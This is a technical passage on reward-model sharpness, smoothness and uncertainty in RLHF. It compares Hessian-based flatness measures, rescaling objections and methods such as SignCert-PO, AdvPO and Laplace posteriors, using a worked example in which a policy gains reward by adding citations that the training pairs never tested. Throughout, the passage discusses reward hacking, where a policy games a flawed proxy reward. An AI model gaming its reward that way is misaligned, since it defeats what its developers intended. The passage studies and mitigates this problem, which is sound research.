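The penalty's own curvature adds at most 0.001 to each eigenvalue, too little to explain the increase. For a linear classifier, smaller weights mean a smoother function, so weight decay made this one smoother and sharper. The classifier also generalized better. Granziol found the same rise in sharpness in networks with hidden layers.

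In reward models, the growth can occur in the features instead of the head. Hong and colleagues trained four reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the length of the head stayed between about 0.98 and 1.005, while the distance between the features of preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to keeping the head at (1, 0) and stretching u from (2, 0) to (10, 0). The margin is again 10, but the trace for the head falls only to 0.0045. The slope in the features is still 1, but if the stretching is uniform, the score is five times as steep in the text embeddings, which a developer who monitored only ‖w‖ would miss.

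Misranked pairs limit how far the margins grow. If 12% of the labels in the example favoured the other response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 2. It would be lowest at a margin of 10 only if about one label in 22,000 favoured the other response. But a large network can memorize the misranked pairs and keep raising its margins on the training pairs. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies this drift toward certainty as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training and adds a penalty that keeps the best margin finite.

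Held-out loss can reveal excessive scale even when curvature does not. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly, with a margin of 2 on those pairs and −2 on the rest. Multiplying its scores by 5 leaves the accuracy at 70% but raises the held-out loss from 0.73 to 3.0, because the loss from incorrect rankings grows by more than the loss from correct rankings shrinks. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) reports this effect in a digit classifier, where cross-entropy rose when the weights were larger, and attributes the rise to misclassified test images.

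#### Does scale matter if the ranking is unchanged?

Multiplying a reward by 5 does no harm in best-of-n selection, which still picks the same response because the ranking is unchanged.

In training with a KL penalty, however, the size of the score matters. The objective becomes

5·E[r] − β·KL = 5·(E[r] − (β/5)·KL)

The best policy for the multiplied reward is therefore the best policy for the original reward with a penalty a fifth as strong. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, their original scores differ by 1, and β = 1. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time under the original reward and 99.3% of the time under the multiplied one.

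The developer can cancel this effect by multiplying β by 5 or by scaling all rewards to a common spread before training. Differences in scale do more damage when the developer reuses a β chosen for another reward model, or when the reward also has a steep slope along a feature that training never tested.

### Both at once

Relative sharpness, which multiplies the Hessian trace by ‖w‖², does separate the first two heads. It is 0.42 for head (1, 0) and 26 × 0.42 = 10.9 for head (1, 5). Multiplying head (1, 5) by 5 defeats it:

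| Head | Slope | Hessian trace | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (1, 5) | 5.1 | 0.42 | 10.9 |
| (2, 10) | 10.2 | 0.071 | 7.3 |
| (3, 15) | 15.3 | 0.0099 | 2.3 |
| (4, 20) | 20.4 | 0.0013 | 0.56 |
| (5, 25) | 25.5 | 0.00018 | 0.118 |

Head (5, 25) has less than a third of the relative sharpness of head (1, 0) but is about 25 times as steep. It gives a policy 25 points for each extra citation.

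Rescaling the heads to the same margin before comparing them solves this. With a margin of 2, head (5, 25) becomes (1, 5) and its relative sharpness is 10.9 again. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) similarly keeps a classifier's weights at a fixed norm and puts the overall scale in a separate parameter, because cross-entropy changes when the weights grow. With this normalization, flatter minima generalized better in its experiments.

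The rescaled comparison works because of the factor ‖w‖². At equal margins on the same training pairs, all the heads have the same Hessian trace, so their relative sharpness differs only because ‖w‖ differs. For a linear head, a developer could compare ‖w‖ at equal margins without computing the Hessian.

Perturbing the weights by a larger amount also helps. Suppose we move each head by 20% of its length in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. For head (1, 0), the margin falls from 2 to 1.6 and the loss rises by 0.057. For head (5, 25), the margin falls from 10 to −0.2 and the loss rises by 0.80. With a 10% perturbation, the ranking is wrong again. The loss rises by 0.026 for head (1, 0) but only 0.007 for head (5, 25), because the margin of head (5, 25) is still almost 5. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues, who found that the size of the perturbation usually matters much more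 than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue, though their evidence concerns generalization in classifiers, not the steepness of rewards.

### Rescaling the layers

The fourth construction goes the other way and makes a smooth function sharp. It uses the network f(x) = a(w·x) from the section on network layers, with a = 1, w = (1, 2), one training input x = (3, 4) and a target of 11. Now multiply w by 10 and divide a by 10:

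| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a = 1, w = (1, 2) | a = 0.1, w = (10, 20) |
| Output at x | 11 | 11 |
| Input gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Curvature along w | 25 | 0.25 |
| Curvature along a | 121 | 12,100 |
| Hessian trace | 146 | about 12,100 |

Both versions give the same output at every input, so any policy would receive the same rewards from either. The change loosens Ma and Ying's bound on the squared input gradient from 29.2 to about 242,000, while the true value remains 5.

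This is an instance of Dinh and colleagues' argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A ReLU neuron's output doubles when its incoming weights double, so multiplying one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged. This multiplies the curvature in the first layer by 1/α² and the curvature in the second by α². They prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

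Their argument also covers measures that don't use the Hessian. If the norm of the first layer's weights is small enough, a ball of any fixed radius around the network's weights includes a point where that layer is zero. The network's output is constant at that point, so the worst loss in the ball is at least as high as that of the best constant function. The volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss cannot rank minima either, because it is infinite for every minimum of these networks.

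Typical text reward models allow the same kind of rescaling, because many transformers multiply each feature by a learned gain just before the linear head. Multiplying all the gains by 10 and dividing the head's weights w by 10 leaves every score unchanged, so a small ‖w‖ does not by itself indicate a smooth reward.

#### How much the objection proves

Rescaling two layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. Multiplying w by c and dividing a by c changes the trace in the example to 25/c² + 121c², which never falls below 110. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues in defence of flatness that this rescaling cannot change a large ratio between two eigenvalues within one layer, so some sharp minima have no flat equivalent. But Dinh and colleagues also consider weight normalization, which stores a weight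 vector's direction and length separately. The stored direction vector can have any length, and changing that length can make the nonzero curvature along it arbitrarily small or large.

Granziol responds that rescaling changes gradients just as arbitrarily as it changes Hessians, yet gradient descent finds good solutions in practice. Experiments in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) give some support for discounting extreme cases. After the weights of image classifiers were rescaled, further training quickly returned flatness to more typical values. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to end at a version like a = 0.1, w = (10, 20). The rescaling objection matters less for comparing training runs that share an architecture and an optimizer than for comparing reward models from different developers. Even with one architecture,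 though, Zhang and colleagues found that some optimizers considerably weakened the correlation between flatness and generalization.

Weight decay can reduce the sharpness that comes from rescaling weights, but it can increase the sharpness that comes from small margins. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) illustrates rescaling with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², whose minima all satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. The Hessian trace is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Weight decay favours (1, 1) because it has the smaller norm, and in this example it is also the flatter minimum. In the two-feature reward model, weight decay reduces the margin and makes the minimum sharper. A change in the Hessian trace after adding weight decay is therefore weak evidence about smoothness unless one knows which effect was larger.

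### Measures that ignore rescaling

Relative sharpness and similar measures are the usual response to Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies relative sharpness to each layer and also defines a version that uses the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace. In the fourth construction, relative sharpness is 5 × 25 = 125 for w and 121 for a, and the rescaling changes neither value. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) proposes another measure that rescaling does not affect. This measure distinguished networks trained on random labels in a test where an earlier definition of flatness failed.

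Zhang and colleagues point out that measures that treat a layer as a unit are unaffected by rescaling a whole layer, but can still change when a single neuron is rescaled. In a network with two hidden neurons, an input of 1, and all four weights equal to 1, the first layer has a squared norm of 2 and a Hessian trace of 2 at exact fit, so its relative sharpness is 4. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the squared norm becomes 101 and the trace 1.01, giving a relative sharpness of about 102.

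Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem with an adaptive Hessian, which multiplies the curvature along each weight by the square of that weight. In the two-neuron network, its trace for the first layer is 2 before and after the change. But the adaptive trace cannot distinguish heads (1, 0) and (1, 5). It is 0.42 for both, because the curvature along w₂ is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 25.

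Relative sharpness can detect head (1, 5) only because it depends on the units of each feature. Suppose the feature extractor counts citations in tens and the head compensates with a weight of 50. Every response's score stays the same, but relative sharpness rises from 10.9 to about 1,050, and the slope in the features rises from 5.1 to 50. Dinh and colleagues likewise criticize input gradients for depending on how one preprocesses the input.

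Another line of work measures sharpness relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights. In theory, this measure does not depend on the parameterization. In the experiments of *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), rescaling the layers still changed it, but far less than it changed ordinary sharpness. The change remains because the practical estimate of the matrix uses gradients on the training data, and the effect of rescaling on these gradients does not cancel out.

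*Rényi Sharpness* describes invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to correlate usefully with generalization. The function norm is the most robust of the complexity measures that Cheng and colleagues pair with sharpness. It is the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs, after removing any constant that does not affect the predictions. For a reward model, removing that constant would mean subtracting each prompt's average score. Head (5, 0) would then have five times the function norm of head (1, 0), but head (1, 5) would have the same norm as head (1, 0) unless the reference set included responses to the same prompt that differed in their citations.

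### Equal boundaries, unequal weight sensitivity

In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, Cicek and Soatto (2018) compared networks that compute almost the same function but differ in size. Rescaling cannot explain the differences they found, because the networks have different numbers of weights. They used a two-dimensional dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, each with 4 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points. They trained three networks, each with four hidden layers. One network had 1,000 neurons per layer, another 2,500 and the third 10,000. Virtual adversarial training made the networks smooth by penalizing changes in their predictions under the worst small perturbation of each input.

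The three decision boundaries overlapped and the predicted probabilities were almost identical, so the networks were about equally smooth. Cicek and Soatto then moved the weights uphill on the training loss with a learning rate of 0.005. Each network's loss stayed nearly constant at first and then increased suddenly. Larger networks took more steps before the loss rose visibly.

The experiment shows that equally smooth networks can differ in their sensitivity to changes in their weights, but the number of steps is a rough measure of that sensitivity. The length of each step depends on the gradient at that point, so a network that starts with a slightly smaller gradient moves more slowly. Perturbing the weights by a fixed fraction of their size would give a cleaner comparison.

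They also tested whether smoothing the inputs and smoothing the weights help in different ways. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and the rest unlabelled, test error was 11.8% with input smoothing, 12.0% with weight smoothing and 10.1% with both. All three runs also encouraged confident predictions on the unlabelled images. On photographs of house numbers, the errors were 4.1%, 4.9% and 3.6%, in the same order. If the two methods had the same effect, combining them would probably have helped less.

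### Which measure detects which case

The table compares each altered head with head (1, 0). A useful measure should rise when the slope rises and stay the same when only the parameterization changes.

| | Head (1, 0) | Unseen feature: (1, 5) | Larger scale: (5, 0) | Both: (5, 25) | Rescaled layers, same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 5.1 | 5 | 25.5 | Unchanged |
| Hessian trace, largest eigenvalue | 0.42 | 0.42 (missed) | 0.00018 (reversed) | 0.00018 (reversed) | 146 to 12,100 (false alarm) |
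| Adaptive Hessian trace | 0.42 | 0.42 (missed) | 0.0045 (reversed) | 0.0045 (reversed) | Unchanged |
| Relative sharpness | 0.42 | 10.9 (detected) | 0.0045 (reversed) | 0.118 (reversed) | Unchanged |
| Relative sharpness at a margin of 2 | 0.42 | 10.9 (detected) | 0.42 (missed) | 10.9 (detected) | Unchanged |
| Worst rise in loss, head moved by 20% of its length | 0.057 | 0.59 (detected) | 0.0003 (reversed) | 0.80 (detected) | Unchanged if each layer moves in proportion to its norm |

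SAM's worst loss in a ball of fixed radius leads to the same conclusions as the Hessian trace. None of the measures can detect a larger scale on its own, but the average margin or the held-out loss can.

### What helps with an unseen feature

Weight decay removes the slope along a feature that never differs, because the training loss doesn't depend on that slope. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and λ = 0.238, the best head in the example is (1, 0), whatever the starting weights. The penalty also prevents the margin from growing to 10. Moving from head (5, 25) to (1, 0) raises the Hessian trace about 2,300-fold and relative sharpness from 0.118 to 0.42, so a developer who selected the flattest head would reject the repaired head.

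How well this works depends on how long training runs. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of the weight, so after 10,000 steps w₂ has fallen only from 5 to 4.95. Starting the head at zero would be more effective here, since w₂ would stay at zero.

Neither method works if the irrelevant feature always changes together with the relevant one. Suppose the preferred response always has an accuracy advantage of 2 and two more citations, so that u = (2, 2). Any head with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives a margin of 2, and the shortest is (0.5, 0.5). Weight decay would therefore keep half a point of reward for each citation.

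Adding data that vary the missing feature solves both problems. Suppose the developer collects pairs that differ only by two citations, and annotators split evenly between the two responses. The average loss on these pairs is 0.69 for head (1, 0) and 5.0 for head (1, 5), so training quickly reduces w₂. The Hessian trace on the same pairs is 1.0 for head (1, 0) and 0.00018 for head (1, 5), so choosing the head with lower curvature would still select the wrong one.

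The developer has to know which features to vary. *reWordBench* suggests that many may be missing, since the accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially on its altered inputs, sometimes to well below chance. Comparing responses from the policy during training can vary a feature without anyone naming it, because a policy that exploits citations will produce responses with different numbers of them.

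## Perturbing the reward model's weights at the policy's own outputs

Heads (1, 0) and (1, 5) from the previous section have the same training loss, but their scores for a response with one extra citation differ by 5 points. One can find this difference by perturbing the weights and rescoring a response that the policy has just written. For small perturbations, the change in score depends on ∇_θ r(x, y), the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. This sensitivity lies between flatness and smoothness, because it involves perturbing the weights, as flatness does, but measures the effect on the score of a response outside the training data.

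A score with a large gradient can still be reliable if the training data determine the weights it depends on. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) therefore perturbs the weights only along directions in which the Hessian of the training loss has small eigenvalues, which gives a family of models that fit the data about equally well. To first order, the paper's score for a new input is proportional to the standard deviation of these models' predictions. In the two-feature example, the only flat direction is w₂, so the models differ in how much they reward an extra citation but not extra accuracy.

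Here a flat direction means missing evidence, whereas Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the same slack in the weights as simplicity.

### Sign-Certified Policy Optimization

In Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), Ono and colleagues perturb the reward model's weights during policy training, without using the reward model's training data. They assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. The advantage A_j of response j is its score minus the average score of its group, the responses to the same prompt. If the sign is wrong, the policy update makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

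The certified sign-preservation radius Δ_j is the largest distance that the reward model's weights can move, in any direction, without changing the sign of A_j. For a linear head on fixed features, it has a closed form:

1. The advantage is A_j = w·(h_j − h̄), where h_j is the feature vector of response j and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The constant b cancels.
2. Changing the head from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δ·(h_j − h̄).
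3. Among all δ of length ε, the one that points directly against the current sign reduces the size of the advantage by ε‖h_j − h̄‖.
4. The advantage reaches zero when ε equals

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

A response with an advantage of 1 and features at distance 10 from the group's average has a radius of 0.1. A response with an advantage of 0.5 at distance 2 has a radius of 0.25, so the sign of its advantage is more robust even though the advantage is smaller.

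Ono and colleagues interpret a small radius as a sign that the preference is weak or that the response is an outlier in feature space. But distance alone cannot make the radius small, because doubling h_j − h̄ also doubles A_j and the two changes cancel. The radius depends only on the slope of the score in the direction in which the response differs from its group. It is largest, at ‖w‖, when that direction is the one in which the score rises fastest.

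#### The reweighted update

For each response, SignCert-PO replaces the advantage with its worst value over all heads within distance ε of w. For a positive advantage this is the lowest value, and for a negative one the highest. Both cases give the same formula:

new A_j = (1 − ε/Δ_j) · A_j

With ε = 0.2, a response with radius 1 keeps 80% of its advantage and one with radius 0.25 keeps 20%. A response with radius 0.1 gets a weight of −1, so an above-average score makes the response less likely.

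These reversals are common by design, because the method sets ε to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch and does not clip negative weights at zero. At a quantile of 0.4, which worked best for the smallest policy in the experiments, about 40% of the responses receive an update with the opposite sign. Because ε is computed from the radii, multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the weights unchanged.

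Each response has its own worst-case head, which is stricter than using one head for the whole group. Choosing a shared head to minimize the sum of the advantages would have no effect, because that sum is zero for every head. If the shared head instead minimizes the policy's average reward, it adds a single penalty, ε times the length of the average feature vector. The gradient of this penalty contains no term for how reliable the sign of each response's advantage is.

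The method targets signs and can miss errors in magnitude, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the average is 1 and the third response has an advantage of +1. If the reward model gives the last response 9 instead of 1, the average rises to 3 and the third response's advantage becomes −1, although its own score is correct.

### Head weights, features or all weights

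Ono and colleagues derive a radius for each of three kinds of perturbation. In the table, a is the absolute value of the advantage.

| What moves | Radius | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights w | a / ‖h_j − h̄‖ | Slope of the score along the response's deviation from its group |
| Features h | a / ‖w‖ | Size of the advantage, since ‖w‖ is the same for every response |
| All weights θ | a / ‖∇_θ A_j‖ | Sensitivity of the advantage to the whole network |

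The feature radius measures smoothness, since it estimates how far the features must move before the sign changes. The radius for all weights is a first-order approximation, and computing it requires a separate gradient for each response, which exhausted the available memory even with fairly small reward models. SignCert-PO therefore uses the head radius.

The head radius is never smaller than the radius computed over all weights, because the squared gradient norm over all weights is ‖h_j − h̄‖² plus a term for the feature extractor. Leaving out the extractor can therefore only make the sign look more robust. The two radii may still rank responses differently.

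To check the ranking, Ono and colleagues generated eight summaries for each of 500 prompts and computed each one's head radius. They then added random noise elsewhere in the reward model, ten times for each kind of noise, and recorded how often the advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between the head radius and this frequency was 0.72 when they perturbed the whole model and 0.67 when they perturbed the input embeddings. The whole-model correlation stayed about the same throughout policy training.

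The second result is one of the few that directly link weight sensitivity to input sensitivity in a reward model. However, the sign of a large advantage is harder to flip under any kind of noise, so |A_j| alone could produce much of both correlations. The noise was also random, whereas policy optimization favors changes that raise the score.

A sign that is robust to noise can still be wrong, so Ono and colleagues compared the signs with those of a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for the true reward. They found higher agreement among responses with larger radii but report no correlation coefficient for this comparison.

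### Results of policy training

The main experiments covered summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and following instructions from AlpacaFarm. A gold reward model labelled the preference pairs, and each proxy reward model was trained on those labels. The table gives the percentage of the trained policy's responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response. Dr.GRPO is the same policy optimization without the reweighting. UWO penalizes disagreement among three reward models, BSPO discourages responses that the initial policy was unlikely to produce, and AdvPO penalizes uncertainty about the head.

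| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
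| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest value in five of the six settings, but its lead is large in only two, Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three, it leads AdvPO by 1.2 to 2.9 points, which is less than or close to the variation between its own runs, and two of those comparisons include only one AdvPO run each. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

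With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, BSPO wins by 12 points and SignCert-PO does no better than Dr.GRPO. Raising the quantile from 0.1 to 0.5 in this setting increased the proxy's average accuracy during training from 67.1% to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%. Keeping the policy where the reward model ranks responses correctly can also keep it away from better responses.

SignCert-PO reduced reward hacking most clearly on Pythia 1B. Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% partway through training and then dropped to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Most of the final difference comes from Dr.GRPO's collapse, which stopping at the right time would have avoided, though a developer without a gold model may not know when to stop. The methods ranked in the same order when an unrelated language model judged the summaries.

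SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the reweighting. With β = 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO at the same penalty.

The amount of preference data also changed the outcome. With about 1.2 million pairs, SignCert-PO's win rates were 67% to 78% across the six quantiles tested, compared with 55% for Dr.GRPO. With 2.3 million pairs, its win rates were 43% to 56%, compared with 64% for Dr.GRPO. Ono and colleagues attribute the poorer results with more data to overfitting in the reward model.

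Most of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO does not depend on the geometry of the head. When Ono and colleagues replaced the head radius with the feature radius, so that the weight depended only on the size of the advantage, Pythia 1B reached 54.3%. This simpler rule subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage, so responses near the group's average lose the largest share. It accounts for 33 of the 39 points gained, and the remaining 6 are the evidence that sensitivity to the head adds something.

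### A direction that the training pairs never tested

SignCert-PO can make reward hacking worse if the reward model has a large weight on a feature that training left untested. The following calculations apply it to head (1, 5). They use only Ono and colleagues' formulas but are not from their paper.

Suppose the four responses in a group differ from the group average by (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the first number is accuracy and the second is citations. Their advantages are 1, −1, 5 and −5. The radius is 1 for the two responses that differ in accuracy and 5 for the two that differ in citations, so the method treats the exploitable feature as five times as reliable. At a quantile of 0.25, ε equals 1. The weights are then 0 for accuracy and 0.8 for citations, so the policy learns only to add citations.

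This happens because the radius along any direction is the reward model's slope in that direction. The ball of possible heads has the same width in every direction, so it allows an error of up to ε in either the citation weight or the accuracy weight. That error looks small relative to a weight of 5.

Ono and colleagues demonstrate the opposite arrangement with a choice among eight actions. Their reward model gave a weight of 1 to the reliable features and 0.4 to the exploitable ones, whose true weight was −0.1. The exploitable actions had the highest advantages but small radii, and SignCert-PO suppressed them. The method thus handles errors that come with a shallow slope, but a large, systematic error such as the weight of 5 passes the test.

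### A Laplace posterior over the head

The ball can be replaced by an ellipsoid that is narrow where the training data determine the head and wide where they don't. The Laplace approximation, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics, supplies one by treating the head as a Gaussian random vector centred on the trained weights. Its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance, is

P = Σ σ(m_i)(1 − σ(m_i)) u_i u_iᵀ + λI

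The sum runs over the training pairs, where m_i is the margin of pair i and u_i is the difference between its two feature vectors. The prior precision λ expresses how close to zero we expect the weights to be before seeing any data. The sum is the Hessian of the total training loss with respect to the head, so a flatter loss gives a wider posterior.

For a response that differs from its group by d = h_j − h̄, the advantage then has a standard deviation of √(dᵀP⁻¹d). Ono and colleagues show that dividing |A_j| by this standard deviation gives the ellipsoid's radius in units of the posterior's spread. They call this ratio z_j. Under the posterior, the advantage's sign is wrong with probability Φ(−z_j), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This version requires the reward model's training data, so SignCert-PO does not use it.

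If the two-feature example has 100 training pairs with u = (2, 0) and a margin of 2, and λ = 0.01, the precision is 100 × 0.105 × 4 + 0.01 = 42.0 along accuracy and 0.01 along citations. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.15 and 10. The table compares the two radii, including for the head multiplied by 5. These are again calculations from the formulas, not published results.

| | Accuracy (trained) | Citations (unseen) |
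|---|---|---|
| Head (1, 5), SignCert-PO's radius | 1 | 5 |
| Head (1, 5), posterior z | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Head (5, 25), SignCert-PO's radius | 5 | 25 |
| Head (5, 25), posterior z | 0.84 | 2.5 |

For head (1, 5), the citation advantage has a 31% posterior probability of having the wrong sign. With the same group of four responses and a quantile of 0.25, citations get a weight of 0 and accuracy gets a weight of 0.92.

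Multiplying the head by 5 reverses this result. The margin rises to 10, which almost eliminates the curvature on the training pairs and leaves the accuracy weight nearly as uncertain as if those pairs had not tested it. The citation weight grows to 25, but its standard deviation remains 10. The Laplace posterior therefore has the same weakness as the Hessian trace, since an overconfident reward model makes well-tested directions look uncertain.

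For head (1, 5), the posterior implies less confidence in citations than in accuracy only if λ is below about 1.75. Strictly, the approximation applies only at the posterior's maximum, where the prior would have pulled the citation weight to zero. The example therefore describes a head whose training stopped before this happened.

#### Bayesian reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the Laplace approximation beyond the head, to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. It linearized the reward in these weights, so the variance of a response's score is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights and Σ is their posterior covariance. The variance is large when the score is sensitive to weights that the training data leave uncertain. The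 method subtracts a multiple of the variance, or of its square root, from the score.

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in best-of-n selection with a reward model of 70 million parameters and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall when n became large. The penalty reduced this decline. It also grew with n, as expected if the selected responses move further from the training data. Adding the penalty to an ensemble of reward models improved the results further. The reward model was very small, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the approximation works for large ones.

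### AdvPO and its treatment of the data

AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced, also replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. It summarizes the training data in the matrix

M = λI + Σ h hᵀ

where the sum runs over the features of every preferred and every rejected response. The uncertainty of a new response with features h is b√(hᵀM⁻¹h), and b sets the size of the ellipsoid. The theorem behind this formula assumes an infinitely wide network.

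AdvPO trains the policy against the worst head in the ellipsoid, but chooses one head for the policy's whole distribution. To limit pessimism, it measures the reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers from annotators. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses, the worst head lowers the objective by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This penalizes the policy for moving its average features in a direction that the data cover poorly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

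Their experiments used policies and reward models with 7 billion parameters. The uncertainty generally rose as the proxy's score diverged from the gold score, and it tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models did. In evaluations that combined GPT-4 with human judges, AdvPO beat ordinary policy optimization on 75% of the TL;DR prompts and lost on 18%. It won 55% and lost 39% against a version that used reference responses but no uncertainty, so the references account for part of the gain. Ono and colleagues later tested their own implementation of AdvPO, which improved on Dr.GRPO for Pythia 1B but did worse than Dr.GRPO for Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR.

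The matrix M contains the features of single responses, but a preference pair provides information only about the difference between its two responses' features. In the citation example, suppose the two responses in each of 100 pairs have accuracies of 1 and −1, and both have two citations in half the pairs and four in the other half. Leaving out λ, the entries of M are 200 for accuracy and 2,000 for citations. AdvPO would then treat the citation weight as about three times as well known as the accuracy weight, although no pair provides information about it. This calculation is not from a published source, but it follows from the definition of M. The Laplace posterior avoids the error because it uses u_i, which is zero for citations.

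### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the policy's responses before reinforcement learning, replacing M with the covariance of their features. It shows that this penalty amounts to pessimism about the head. A developer can compute the penalty without the preference data. But the initial policy's responses can again vary freely in a feature that annotators never judged, and the penalty would treat that feature as familiar.

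Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, address how large a penalty should be. They let an adversary change the distribution of a response's reward, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², and the cost has the same coefficient β as the policy's KL penalty, the worst-case reward is

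μ − s²/(2β)

In the example with head (1, 5), suppose a response's features are both zero. With β = 1, one extra unit of accuracy is worth 1 − 0.024/2 = 0.99, while one extra citation is worth 5 − 100/2 = −45, so the policy has no reason to add the citation. With β = 20, the citation is worth 2.5 and the exploit works again. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the formula works only if the variance is well calibrated. The formula also needs a source of variance, which an ensemble provides but a single model made by averaging the ensemble's weights does not.

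Other methods represent or use the uncertainty differently. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains the reward model to output a distribution and lowers the reward of responses it is unsure about. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) tries to avoid excessive pessimism by minimizing the policy's worst-case regret instead of maximizing its worst-case reward. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward. The method perturbs the rewards of the responses directly, not the weights that produce them.

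How well these methods work depends on the underlying reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensembles and Bayesian approaches on accuracy and calibration and found that the model's size and starting weights mattered most. Its results favour starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, which most earlier work did not do. It did not measure how much each method reduces reward hacking.

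Uncertainty about the head can also guide the collection of new data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a head with about 512 parameters after training and uses the posterior to choose which pairs people should compare. In the citation example, the standard deviation of the margin is 10 for a pair that differs by one citation and 0.15 for a pair that differs by one unit of accuracy. A rule that favours uncertain pairs would select pairs that differ in citations first, without anyone having to name that feature, provided that the available responses vary in their number of citations.

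## Flatness in the policy's parameters

The methods in the previous section perturb the reward model's weights θ and measure how the score of a fixed response changes. Other methods keep the reward model fixed and perturb the policy's weights φ. This changes the responses the policy writes, so the change in average reward depends on how the score varies between responses. Flatness in φ is therefore closer to input-space smoothness than flatness in θ is, but it covers only the changes in responses that perturbing φ can produce.

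### What a change in φ tests

Suppose a policy's responses have an average accuracy of φ₁ and an average of φ₂ citations. Under head (1, 5), the average reward is J = φ₁ + 5φ₂, and its gradient with respect to φ has length 5.1. Under head (1, 0), the length is 1. The two heads have the same reward-model training loss but different gradient lengths in φ, and computing these gradients requires no preference labels.

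The gradient with respect to φ also depends on the policy, because the chain rule multiplies the reward's input gradient by the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the policy's output with respect to φ. If a unit change in φ₂ adds only 0.01 citations, the gradient under head (1, 5) has length 1.001, although the reward is as steep in its inputs as before.

For a language model, the gradient of J is the average, over sampled responses, of each response's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. It therefore depends mainly on differences in score among responses that the policy already writes. A response with a probability of one in a billion barely affects the gradient unless its score is enormous.

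| | Perturbing θ | Perturbing φ |
|---|---|---|
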